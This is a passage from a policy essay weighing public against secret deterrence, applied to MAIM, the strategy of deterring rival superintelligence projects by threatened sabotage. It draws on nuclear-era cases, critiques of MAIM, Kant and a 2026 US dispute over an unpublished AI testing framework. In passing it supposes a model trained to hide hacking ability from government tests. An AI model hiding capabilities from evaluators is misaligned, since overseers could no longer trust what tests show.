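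Fearon's account gives advocates of publicity a strong argument for revealing resolve, but a weaker one for revealing military capabilities. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence, and they knew how far recent reforms had improved their army. Most historians believe Japan would have accepted a compromise, but Russia saw no need to offer one to a power it considered weaker. Japan could not easily correct this mistake, because the Russians would have dismissed a boast, and explaining how it planned to win would have helped them prevent it.

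### Hidden and visible deterrents

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the Soviet Union sent four diesel submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (Savranskaya, 2005) reported that the American forces hunting them did not know about the torpedoes. On 27 October, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface. When it did, aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above it, shone searchlights at it and fired their cannon close by. According to the National Security Archive (2022), which publishes declassified documents, the captain thought war had started. He ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo.

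A signalling officer blocking the narrow stairway delayed the captain long enough for Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, to call him back. Arkhipov had realised that the Americans were signalling, and the captain's order never reached the torpedo crew. Witnesses disagree about the details. Vadim Orlov's recollections, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), place the captain's outburst before the submarine surfaced. In his only known public account, Arkhipov avoids the question of nuclear weapons.

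The torpedo could not make the Americans more careful, because they did not know it was there. Had they known, they might have kept their distance or tried harder to destroy the submarines. There is also little sign that Moscow meant the torpedoes as a deterrent. The captains had spoken instructions to use them if an American attack holed their hulls. The B-59 case is therefore stronger evidence that secret weapons make accidents more likely than it is that secret deterrents fail. It also suggests that sending a message is not enough. The National Security Archive (2012) found that the United States had described its surfacing signals to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders said they never received the message.

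When Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israel probably had usable nuclear weapons but had never acknowledged them. The attack is weaker evidence than it first appears that secrecy undermines deterrence, because Egypt and Syria may have known about the weapons anyway. Adam Raz's *The Significance of the Reputed Yom Kippur War Nuclear Affair* quotes Arnan Azaryahu, a former aide to an Israeli minister, who said the Arabs were sure that Israel had nuclear weapons. Raz adds that Israel kept its position ambiguous partly because some of its leaders thought an open nuclear threat would make the country less safe.

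Israel's conventional forces were well known, and they did not deter the attack either. *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* (Cohen and Davis, 2012) describes how American officials assumed until the last moment that Israel's overwhelming superiority would prevent a war. Egypt had lost the Sinai Peninsula to Israel in 1967, so holding back meant accepting that loss for longer. Egypt may also have doubted that Israel would use nuclear weapons in a limited war over occupied land. The Week's *Did the Israelis use nuclear blackmail against the U.S.?* presents another reading of the war, in which the nuclear threat was one reason the Arab states kept their aims limited. If so, Israel's unacknowledged deterrent partly worked, because its rivals had found out about it.

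Twenty years after *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union built something like the film's machine and kept it secret. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes the system, Perimeter, which entered service in 1985. Once a senior official switched it on in a crisis, it would monitor sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, it would give the crew on duty in a protected bunker the authority to launch. Special missiles would then fly over the country and radio firing orders to whatever weapons had survived.

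Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that a small team would carry out certain mechanical procedures and machines would do the rest. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped build Perimeter, told Thompson that the people in the bunker could choose whether to launch.

Perimeter could have been a powerful deterrent, because killing the Soviet leadership first would not have let an attacker escape retaliation. But the Soviet military did not tell the Americans about it, or even the Soviet Union's chief arms negotiator. The United States kept a command post in the air from 1961 to 1990 as a similar safeguard, and told the Soviets about it to deter them.

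In an interview published by KPBS (2009), Thompson gave several reasons for the Soviet silence. The military was secretive by habit, and it feared that the Americans would disable or trick the system. But Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. If they knew that retaliation was certain, they could wait to find out whether a radar warning was a real attack or a flock of geese. Thompson thinks Perimeter made the world safer overall. A secret capability can therefore be useful without deterring a rival. The United States never launched the attack that Perimeter was meant to answer, and the known Soviet missiles may have been enough to deter it. Secrecy was still risky, because an American planner in a crisis might have believed that a strike on Moscow's leaders would prevent retaliation.

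Blair's article, published in the *New York Times* in October 1993, did little to change this. James Woolsey was director of the CIA at the time. When Thompson told him about the system some sixteen years later, he replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Information can be public for years without reaching the people who would need it in a crisis.

The Maginot Line is the standard example of a deterrent that was too well known. Between the world wars, France built more than a hundred miles of fortifications along its border with Germany and did little to hide them. German planners knew that the line stopped at the Belgian border, and in 1940 their army went around it through Belgium. The forts may still have discouraged the direct attack they were designed to stop, and France could hardly have concealed them. Knowing where they ended helped Germany most. Similarly,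 the owner of an AI data centre may deter intruders by announcing that the site is well defended, but publishing a list of the gaps in its defences would show them where to try to get in.

### Why cyber capabilities are the hard case

Gartzke and Lindsay think nuclear weapons are unusually good for deterrence because they remain dangerous even when the enemy knows about them. A government that knows all about a rival's missiles still cannot be sure of stopping every one, and a single missile could destroy its capital. The Soviet Union could parade missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases without losing much.

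A state usually can't reveal a cyber capability without weakening it. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software makers fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A state that describes a cyber threat in enough detail to convince its target has probably told the target how to block it. If the state stays vague, the target can't tell the threat from a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that most cyber capabilities are more useful for winning a conflict than for deterring one.

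The rule that an unknown threat cannot deter has some exceptions. A state can build a general reputation for skill at hacking, as the United States probably did after Stuxnet was discovered and Edward Snowden leaked details of its surveillance, although it had wanted to keep both secret. An attacker might also hide devices in hardware that the target could not find and remove before a crisis ended. The attacker could then reveal the threat during the crisis and still have time to carry it out.

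Secret access to a rival's most important systems can make war more likely. Gartzke and Lindsay's main example is a state that hacks the network a rival would use to launch its nuclear weapons. The attacker knows the rival's weapons may not work, but the rival does not, so it bargains as though they will. This is Fearon's problem of incompatible expectations, and the attacker cannot solve it without giving up its advantage.

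MAIM could produce the same problem. One government might think it has an 80 per cent chance of wrecking a foreign AI project, while the government behind the project thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of success. Their estimates add up to 160 per cent, which would be too high for any settlement in Fearon's example. The second government might have agreed to stop if it had known how exposed its project was.

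In August 2017 two scholars disagreed about what happens when a cyber capability becomes public. Rovner (2017), in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?*, described research he had done with the computer scientist Tyler Moore on the aftermath of Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks. Stuxnet had spread far beyond Iran, infecting more than 100,000 computers. But people kept using the internet in record numbers, companies invested more in security, and most governments continued to work with the United States on cybersecurity. The main exception was China, which suspended cooperation in 2014, though perhaps for other reasons. Rovner concluded that fear of extensive and lasting collateral damage need not stop officials from using such weapons.

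Buchanan (2017) replied to Rovner two days later in *Cyber-Operations and the Misunderstood Doomsday Machine*, which opens with Dr. Strangelove's line. He thought Rovner had measured the wrong things, since the number of people who shop online is weak evidence of what governments fear. He pointed out that China had blamed American spying when it withdrew from talks, that many countries had tightened their rules on keeping data at home, and that a wide range had announced cyberwarfare units.

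Buchanan also stressed how easily one state can misread another's hacking, and suggested that a misunderstood doomsday machine may be the only thing worse than a secret one. The US National Security Agency (NSA) once broke into the networks of Chinese military hackers to learn how to defend against them. American officials considered this defensive, but Buchanan doubts the Chinese would have agreed if they had discovered it.

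Neither scholar was asking whether exposure deterred anyone, and the United States had not chosen the exposures they discussed. But Buchanan's point about misreading is a serious problem for MAIM. An intruder in an AI company's network might be there to watch the project or to prepare to wreck it. MAIM's published ladder puts espionage just below covert sabotage, so a government that has read it may be quicker to assume that a spy it finds is preparing sabotage.

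### Clear ladders and vague red lines

Hendrycks and Khoja expect a published escalation ladder to prevent more misreadings than it causes. If both sides know the possible steps, a government that suffers a limited act of sabotage can recognise it as a warning that worse may follow. They accept the warning from Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues that governments might attack too early on poor intelligence, but they think a clear ladder, continuing talks and verification would reduce this danger. Of the alternatives, they most fear a secret, heavily protected race in which governments panic because they cannot tell what their rivals are doing.

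The escalation ladder does not need an exact red line. Hendrycks and Khoja list precise red lines, strategic ambiguity and continuing communication as separate tools, and MAIM uses all three. They compare a vague red line to the word "reasonable" in law, which influences behaviour although nobody has defined it precisely. They consider tax law, one of the few areas that avoids such terms, particularly fragile. Governments could begin with a broad line against fully autonomous AI research and use regular talks to explain how they would respond to particular developments. If the talks failed, the rival would learn from mild sabotage that it had gone too far.

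Gartzke and Lindsay seem to contradict this when they write that "ambiguity does not deter". They argue that a weak state can make a vague threat as easily as a strong one. The weak state may deter someone by passing for a strong one, but only because other states really have the capability. The two views are compatible if a state is vague about when it would act but its rival has no doubt that it can. For example, American generals hint at a nuclear response to a cyberattack, and everyone knows the United States has nuclear weapons.

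A state enforcing MAIM could also rely on forces that everyone knows about. A missile that can reach a data centre remains a threat after the rival learns of it, especially if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the largest data centres are hard to put underground. But a missile strike is an extreme step, and a rival may doubt that anyone would risk war over a research project whose purpose is unclear. The rival would find a threat of covert hacking more believable, but a state cannot show its hacking tools. A deterrer would therefore probably need both missiles and hacking tools.

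Sabotage also fails as a message if the target doesn't notice it. It is a costly signal in Fearon's terms, because the saboteur uses up a capability and risks retaliation. But Stuxnet, for example, hid its effects from the Iranian engineers while their centrifuges slowly failed. Hendrycks and Khoja plausibly say that sabotage can deter even if the target never learns who was responsible, but it cannot deter a laboratory that blames a failed training run on its own software.

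Even perfect information might not prevent war, because states cannot always trust each other to keep an agreement. This is Fearon's second explanation for war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both of his explanations to superintelligence and puts more weight on this one. A state that is about to become far stronger than its rivals can promise not to take advantage of them, but they cannot hold it to that promise later. They might attack even if they knew exactly how far its superintelligence project had got and how destructive a war would be. Publicity would help here only if it led to agreements that states could verify and enforce, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja hope for.

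### Methods, outsiders and shared understanding

The case for publicity supports disclosing that a threat exists and roughly what would trigger it, but not how it would be carried out. It offers little support for publishing a country's own weaknesses, since revealing them does not usually deter a rival. Justifying a detailed defensive playbook requires a different argument, such as the benefit to defenders.

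Fearon's model also shows that a private author's paper carries little weight as a threat. If a rival ignores even a government's announcement when the government loses nothing by making it, the rival has no reason to believe a think tank about what the government would do.

But a paper can persuade by argument even if it cannot make a credible threat. A reader who distrusts Hendrycks and his co-authors can still check whether large data centres are easy to find, or whether a few factories supply most of the best chips. Fearon notes that analysts with identical information may disagree about the effects of a new technology because the world is complicated. He does not count this as a fully rational cause of war, but it is likely to cause trouble with superintelligence, which nobody has yet built or fought over. Open discussion could reduce such disagreement without anyone having to trust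 a rival's promises.

Publishing a strategy can also create common knowledge that governments can use later. Once officials on both sides have discussed an escalation ladder, and know that their counterparts have too, a government can refer to it in one sentence and expect to be understood. The government still has to make its threat credible, if necessary through actions that involve expense or risk, but it does not have to explain the whole idea during a crisis.

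Public discussion deters only if it reaches the people who make the decisions. Woolsey ran the CIA when Blair described Perimeter in a national newspaper, and the article seems to have made no impression on him. The Americans told Moscow what their signals meant, but the captain of the submarine B-59 did not know. A government that wanted its red lines to work would have to repeat them directly to its rival's leaders and make sure those leaders passed them on to whoever might have to act on them.

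## The case for open debate: norms, legitimacy and the correction of errors

Defenders of open debate want governments and private strategists to publish their reasoning while there is still time to change it. A government that announced its red lines but refused to discuss them would fall short of this. Defenders give three reasons, which people often treat as one. Critics may find mistakes that the strategists missed. The people who would suffer if a strategy failed ought to have a say in it. And states cannot follow a rule, or hold each other to it, unless they know what it says. A government could address one of these concerns and ignore the others. For example, a panel of experts with security clearances might find the mistakes without giving the public any say.

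### Secrecy and mistakes

Arthur Kantrowitz, an American physicist, argued in *The Weapon of Openness* (1989) that countries developing technology in secret eventually fall behind. He accepted that secrecy stops rivals from copying a weapon or preparing against it, but said that a secret programme loses the help of outside experts who might have noticed a flaw. When insiders disagree about a technical question, neither side can call in an independent expert, so the side with more influence tends to win. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism. Officials who get away with these once carry the habit into their next project, and the organisation slowly gets worse at its job.

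The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in secret, which is consistent with Kantrowitz's argument. He thought secrecy could work very well for a short time, because people who have worked in the open bring their habits of criticism with them, and an emergency discourages them from using secrecy to advance their own careers. He expected the damage to come later, if the secrecy outlasted the emergency.

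Kantrowitz gave few examples, and some of the evidence counts against his theory. The US National Security Agency apparently knew about differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking codes, years before academic researchers published it. Several American defence contractors have done secret work since the 1950s without any obvious decline. Private companies also hide their products during development, and many do well, although they soon hear from customers if a product is bad. A defender of Kantrowitz could reply that secret organisations are good at hiding their failures, which is probably true but also makes his theory hard to test.

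Even if Kantrowitz is right about the harms of secrecy, his argument does not establish how much secrecy a government should have. Similarly, almost everyone values personal freedom and can imagine how a power to detain psychiatric patients might go wrong, but this does not settle how many patients doctors should detain. Much depends on whether the harms of secrecy grow over time. A government might reasonably accept harms that stay about the same for as long as the secret is useful, but if they grow, it should expect to do worse the longer it waits to open up.

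### What critics found in MAIM

The argument over MAIM shows what public criticism can do. Within months of its publication in March 2025, several groups of analysts had examined it for faults. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubted that a threat of sabotage would deter, and objected that it was coercive. MAIM may require a rival to give up research that it has already begun and considers legitimate, whereas nuclear deterrence requires it to refrain from an attack. Schelling had pointed out in the 1960s that making an adversary stop something is usually harder than persuading it not to start, partly because everyone can see the adversary give in.

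MIRI compared the proposal with its seven conditions for deterrence and found that the red line was the biggest problem. An AI system that is very good at ordinary programming is also useful for AI research, so a country could quickly move from permitted work to forbidden work. Developers often cannot predict what their own next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would find it even harder.

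MIRI also found a circularity in the suggestion by Hendrycks and colleagues that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections of each other's projects. Without inspections, a state may not be able to tell when a rival has crossed the line, and then its threat gives it little leverage. It might instead have to threaten targets that are easier to find, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or assets unrelated to AI.

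MIRI's doubts about whether sabotage would work came partly from war games. In two tabletop exercises about advanced AI, the players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down but kept going. The analyst had yet to see a game in which hacking or even physical strikes stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence about a real conflict, as MIRI acknowledged, and their results depend on what the organisers assume about sabotage. But it is reasonable to expect sabotage to delay development rather than stop it, because developers who discover damage to a model can go back to an earlier saved version.

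Wildeford and Delaney focused on how MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A country under nuclear attack would probably know who had launched the missiles, but a country whose AI project was attacked might not know who was responsible, because an advanced AI system could imitate another state's methods and coding style. Nuclear retaliation would also almost certainly do terrible damage, whereas sabotage might fail. The owner of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it or move its work elsewhere.

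They added that the target might deter the saboteur. Before hacking an American AI project, China would have to consider American hints that the United States might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Its leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war.

Some of these criticisms built on others. Wildeford and Delaney credited the RAND article with several of their points, and MIRI took much of its framework from an earlier work by Mazarr. The proposal also became more definite. MIRI noted that the red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* was imprecise, but that Hendrycks had since given fully automated AI research as an example. Hendrycks and Khoja kept the main idea in their reply to the critics.

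The critics also proposed alternatives. MIRI wanted red lines much earlier in AI development, around the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Other states could monitor these more easily, but such early limits would delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr favoured mutual restraint, in which the powers would hold back together instead of threatening to sabotage each other.

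In April 2026, Mueller and a RAND colleague offered a different approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026). They advised the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their aim was for the country to be able to survive the race to artificial general intelligence whatever happened, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In the formula for deterrence, MAIM is meant to reduce *p*, the rival's chance of building a dominant AI system. Rideout would mainly reduce *B*, the benefit of having one, because a head start is worth less against a country that can withstand it. A government could publish much of this strategy without threatening anyone. But Rideout would be less useful to a state whose main fear is that a rival will lose control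 of its AI, because the danger would then come from the system itself and might not stop at the rival's borders.

Public debate gave anyone choosing a strategy in 2026 a list of objections to MAIM and several other plans to compare with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* could not have provided these by itself. The debate did not clearly correct MAIM, since its proponents and critics still disagree and no government has tried any of the alternatives for long enough to show that it works better.

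### Whether a classified review would have done as well

Experts with security clearances could have raised most of the same objections in private. Mazarr, for example, has studied deterrence for years and understood red lines without MIRI's help. Classified reviewers would also have known how good their own country's hackers were, which the public critics could only guess, so they might have judged considerably better whether sabotage could do more than delay a project.

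A closed panel also tends to study what its sponsor asks it to study, and nobody else can look at the rest. In 1993, for example, the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but allow officials with legal authority to listen in. The government kept the encryption method secret and invited five outside cryptographers to examine it in confidence. They found no significant risk. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, looked at another part of the system and showed that users could get round the feature that let officials listen. The five had concentrated on the encryption method, so it would be a little unfair to fault them for missing this.

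The choice of reviewers matters too. An official who wanted to adopt MAIM would have had little reason to invite MIRI to review it, since MIRI would rather stop the development of advanced AI much earlier. No Chinese analyst could have taken part, even though a strategy for influencing China depends on what people there believe.

Public criticism can also weaken deterrence, a risk that Kantrowitz's argument leaves out. When American analysts write that sabotage would only delay an AI project, Chinese officials can read it and may conclude that they have less to fear. If the analysts are right, the threat was a bluff that a determined rival might have called anyway, and a government is better off learning that from an article than in a crisis. But if they are wrong about sabotage, their criticism has damaged a deterrent that might have worked.

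MAIM's critics argued about incentives, red lines and the general difficulty of stopping a large project, and none of them had to reveal a method of sabotage to do so. The argument that open debate corrects errors therefore supports discussing strategy openly much more than it supports publishing operational details, which a small group with access to the facts can check.

### Kant's publicity test

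A closed panel that found every mistake would still leave the public out of a decision that could lead to war. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant suggested a way to judge secret policies. He wrote that an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. By this test, a government's policy is unjust if announcing the principle behind it would defeat the policy, because everyone affected would have good reason to resist it. For instance, a minister who plans to break a treaty as soon as it becomes inconvenient could not say so, because nobody would sign a treaty with him.

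One of Kant's examples is close to MAIM. He thought that small states may not join together to attack a neighbour whose power frightens them but which has not yet harmed them. If they announced a principle of attacking first, the powerful state would strike before they did, and they would bring on the disaster they feared.

MAIM's proponents would answer that its principle is public and works better when everyone knows it. Kant gives them some support, since he added that a policy that needs publicity to succeed is in harmony with both justice and politics. A declared red line seems to fit that description better than a secret plan to wreck foreign laboratories. But in Kant's example, the powerful state hears the threat and acts sooner, which is much what MAIM's critics fear a leading AI power would do. Whether MAIM passes the test therefore depends partly on how a rival would in fact respond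 to it.

The test has limits. Kant himself noticed that a state strong enough to ignore resistance can announce an unjust policy and carry it out anyway, so a policy may pass the test and still be wrong. Some reasonable policies also seem to fail it. Police could not catch many burglars if they announced each raid in advance, and a safety inspector learns more from a surprise visit.

The usual answer is to publish the general policy and keep the details of each case secret. Factory owners can know that inspectors may arrive at any time, and accept this as fair, without knowing the date. A government could similarly explain who may authorise sabotage of an AI project, on what legal basis and in what circumstances, without revealing which software flaws it would use. This approach suits intelligence work less well, because a spy often has to deceive people who never agreed to any rules. Kant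 condemned the use of spies, but few governments have followed him. Most democracies keep intelligence work secret and appoint legislators or judges to oversee it.

That arrangement depends on the overseers knowing enough to object, and on the public being able to see that somebody is overseeing the work, even if they cannot see the work itself. A disagreement in the United States in 2026 was largely about whether an AI policy met these conditions.

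### The American dispute over unpublished rules

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models for up to thirty days before release. Some "trusted partners" would also get early access. Ten days later the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide. According to *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, the department relied on export-control powers it had never used in this way. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

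The White House finished its unpublished AI framework around the start of August, and officials explained it to a group of companies on 4 August. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those who would know the details. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described the framework as secret safety measures. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) pointed out that other companies, researchers and American allies would have to guess how the policy worked.

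The secrecy united critics who often disagree about regulation. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns in June, but called its approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They feared that customers unsure of keeping access to American models would turn to Chinese ones. As evidence, they noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June suspension, which is suggestive at best, since share prices rise for many reasons. They wanted Congress and the administration to write a public framework together, and asked for an unclassified reply to their questions, with a classified annex if necessary. The Pentagon also uses this format.

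The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that an unpublished testing regime was contrary to the rule of law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which also favours free markets, told Semafor that the administration was creating a licensing system behind closed doors. The order disclaims compulsory licensing. An analysis in Just Security, a publication on law and national security, argued that the president could not have imposed such a system without authority from Congress. Critics worried that companies might still feel unable to refuse a voluntary review after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

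Other objections concerned favouritism, which Kantrowitz had expected secrecy to encourage. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help them shape the rules and entrench their position. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued that officials were deciding which companies could sell a product, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration about industry's influence on the framework, according to Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026).

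In August, Protect Democracy asked under the Freedom of Information Act for the text of the rules for testing new AI models, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. It argued that the June order classified only the method for deciding which models were advanced enough to count, and that each new model was passing through rules nobody could examine in time to matter. The White House replied that some of its tests might involve classified information. A spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* added that the government did not have to broadcast something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

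The government refused the request on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports, from the official letter, that officials found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. Officials said that disclosing protected material could cause "grave damage to national security". The framework was seven pages long, and another 28 records were mostly emails naming trusted partners, whose names the government said it had drawn from companies' confidential customer lists. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

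Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew exactly how officials tested for hacking ability might train a model to hide that ability. The framework probably also covers how the government will protect models in its possession, which a foreign intelligence service would like to know. But these reasons do not apply to everything in the request. The government relied on an exemption for matters such as internal deliberations and legal advice, rather than national security, for the record that dealt with the framework's legal authority, a draft of the executive order. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the seven-page framework is sensitive, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's claims.

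A Semafor columnist compared the policy to a secret car safety test, but suspected that the government had little to hide because its methods were still primitive. If so, publishing them would not have given rivals much, and might have attracted people who could improve the tests. The administration was also restricting the results. In June, Gizmodo reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause its public reports on AI models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

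The framework is a policy for testing American models, not for deterring China, but it matters for deterrence because a rival is more likely to hold back if it can see the other side holding back too. MIRI describes MAIM as including limits on a state's own AI development as well as threats against its rivals. Even Congress had trouble obtaining the framework document, so Chinese officials could not use it to find out whether the United States placed such limits on its companies.

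### How a rule spreads between states

Publication also affects whether other countries adopt a rule. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described three stages in the life of a norm, or shared standard of proper behaviour. First, a few campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong or that a new one is right. If enough governments agree, the norm reaches a tipping point and spreads quickly as others adopt it for the sake of their reputation. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted and hardly think of breaking it.

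Finnemore and Sikkink's example of a tipping point was the campaign against anti-personnel landmines. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban, and that December more than 120 signed a treaty. But Finnemore and Sikkink also wrote that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without the support of certain critical states. A norm against fully autonomous AI research would need the United States and China, because their companies build most of the leading models. Signatures from a hundred other countries would put pressure on those two governments but would not stop the research.

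A secret rule can hardly get through any of these stages. Campaigners cannot win support for a text that nobody is allowed to read, and a government gains no reputation for keeping a promise that others have never heard of. Likewise, allied governments that might have copied the unpublished American framework, or asked for early access to models under it, did not know its terms.

Secrecy also deprives people of fair warning. The Roman historian Suetonius writes that Caligula imposed new taxes without publishing them, so many people broke the law in ignorance. When the public demanded to see the text, he had it posted in tiny letters in a cramped place where nobody could copy it. Lawyers still treat publication as a basic requirement of law. The United Nations Charter applies a version of this principle to states: they cannot rely on a treaty before any UN body unless they have registered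 it.

Enforcing an unpublished limit on AI research would create a legal problem and could also provoke retaliation. If a state sabotaged a foreign laboratory for crossing a limit that the laboratory's government did not know existed, the state would see the sabotage as enforcement, but the other government would see it as an unprovoked attack. Had that government known about the limit, it might still have objected, but it could have stopped the work in time or disputed the limit through diplomats.

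Publishing a red line does not make it binding law. If the United States announced that fully autonomous AI research was unacceptable, the announcement would be a threat until others accepted it as a rule. But other governments could then ask whether American companies were obeying it, and the United States would find it hard to win their agreement if the companies were not.

### Whether debate makes attacks seem normal

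Norm entrepreneurs can promote dangerous practices as well as good ones. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in *Time* that countries should agree to halt the most advanced AI development and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Two years later a former head of Google helped to write a strategy that includes physical attack as one step of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM could hold only if governments came to see large training runs or data centres as acts of war. Every article on the subject, even a critical one, makes the idea of bombing a data centre a little more familiar.

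This objection is serious, but secrecy may not prevent the same thing from happening. In July 2001 the American ambassador to Israel publicly condemned Israel's targeted killings of suspected militants. In November 2002 the CIA used a drone to kill a suspected al-Qaeda leader in Yemen. Repetition made such strikes normal over the next decade, before the government had offered a full public defence of them. For most of that time American officials said little about them in public. More openness might not have stopped the strikes, because the attacks of September 2001 had changed American opinion, but it would have given opponents a stated policy to argue against while the practice was still new.

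How authors frame a proposal also matters. Yudkowsky wanted force to be used against countries that violated an international agreement, whereas MAIM would allow sabotage before any agreement existed. Someone who remembers only that experts have discussed air strikes on data centres will miss this distinction, and a government looking for an excuse to attack might choose to ignore it. Authors can make such distinctions harder to miss or ignore by stating who would have to authorise an attack, what evidence they would need, and what they should try first.

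## The case for selective disclosure: show the capability, hide the method

Supporters of selective disclosure would reveal enough about a capability to worry a rival, but hide whatever would help the rival prepare. In *Military Demonstration and Disclosure of New Weapons* (1953), the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie described a "continuous conflict" between keeping military technology secure and disclosing it to demonstrate strength. More recently, the political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long have tried to explain when a state will reveal a secret rather than keep it.

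### When a state can afford to reveal a secret

Gartzke and Lindsay described a dilemma for cyber weapons, in which a state may have to expose a capability to prove that it exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) extends this dilemma to all clandestine capabilities, meaning those that exploit a weakness the enemy could repair if it knew about it. Electronic warfare and submarine tracking, like hacking, can depend on secrecy.

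Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argued that a state in a long peacetime competition can gain by revealing some of its clandestine military capabilities. Most scholars had concluded that states have little reason to do so. Green and Long's theory depends on two variables, uniqueness and responsiveness. Uniqueness is whether the state has, or could develop, another way to do the same job. Responsiveness is how quickly and effectively the rival could counter the capability.

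| | Rival could counter it easily | Rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| The state's only way to do the job | Conceal | Depends on the case |
| One of several ways to do the job | Depends on the case | Reveal |

An alleged American programme called CANOPY WING was a clear candidate for concealment. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed it in the early 1980s to interfere with the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. It could have been extremely valuable in a war, but the Soviets could probably have repaired the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans did not hint at it.

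The Americans made the opposite choice in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a civilian airliner, Korean Air Lines Flight 007, and lied about how it happened. The Reagan administration exposed the lie by releasing intercepted Soviet radio conversations. The release showed the Soviets that the Americans could listen to their air defences, but the United States had other ways to gather intelligence. Changing procedures and codes would also have been expensive for the Soviet Air Defence Forces, and Green and Long thought they were likely to resist it.

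Long discussed the timing of disclosure in *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities*, a 2021 podcast from International Security, the journal that published the theory. In a major war, a state will simply use its secret capabilities. In a crisis, it might reveal one to make its rival back down, but the rival could then fix the weakness and reopen the dispute two years later. Unless the state has secured a lasting gain by then, it will have given up the capability for a short delay. Long thinks disclosure is more useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds.

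### How much a rival can counter before disclosure backfires

Some invented numbers show why responsiveness matters. Suppose a rival gains 2 if its AI project survives, loses 3 if someone disrupts it, and gets 0 if it holds back. If the rival puts the chance of disruption at *q*, it values going ahead at

2(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 2 − 5*q*

The rival expects to gain from the project only if *q*, its estimate of the chance of disruption, is below 0.4, so it will stop if its estimate is higher. The deterrer has a 0.8 chance of disrupting the project, but it has kept its methods secret, and the rival puts the chance at 0.3. The rival therefore goes ahead with a project that will probably fail.

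Now suppose the deterrer reveals its capability. The rival believes the disclosure but counters a share, *c*, of the capability. The chance of disruption falls to 0.8 × (1 − *c*), and the rival knows this.

| | True chance of disruption | Rival's estimate | Value to rival of going ahead | Rival's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.5 | Goes ahead |
| Disclosure, 40% countered | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.4 | Stops |
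| Disclosure, 55% countered | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.2 | Goes ahead |
| Disclosure, 70% countered | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.8 | Goes ahead |

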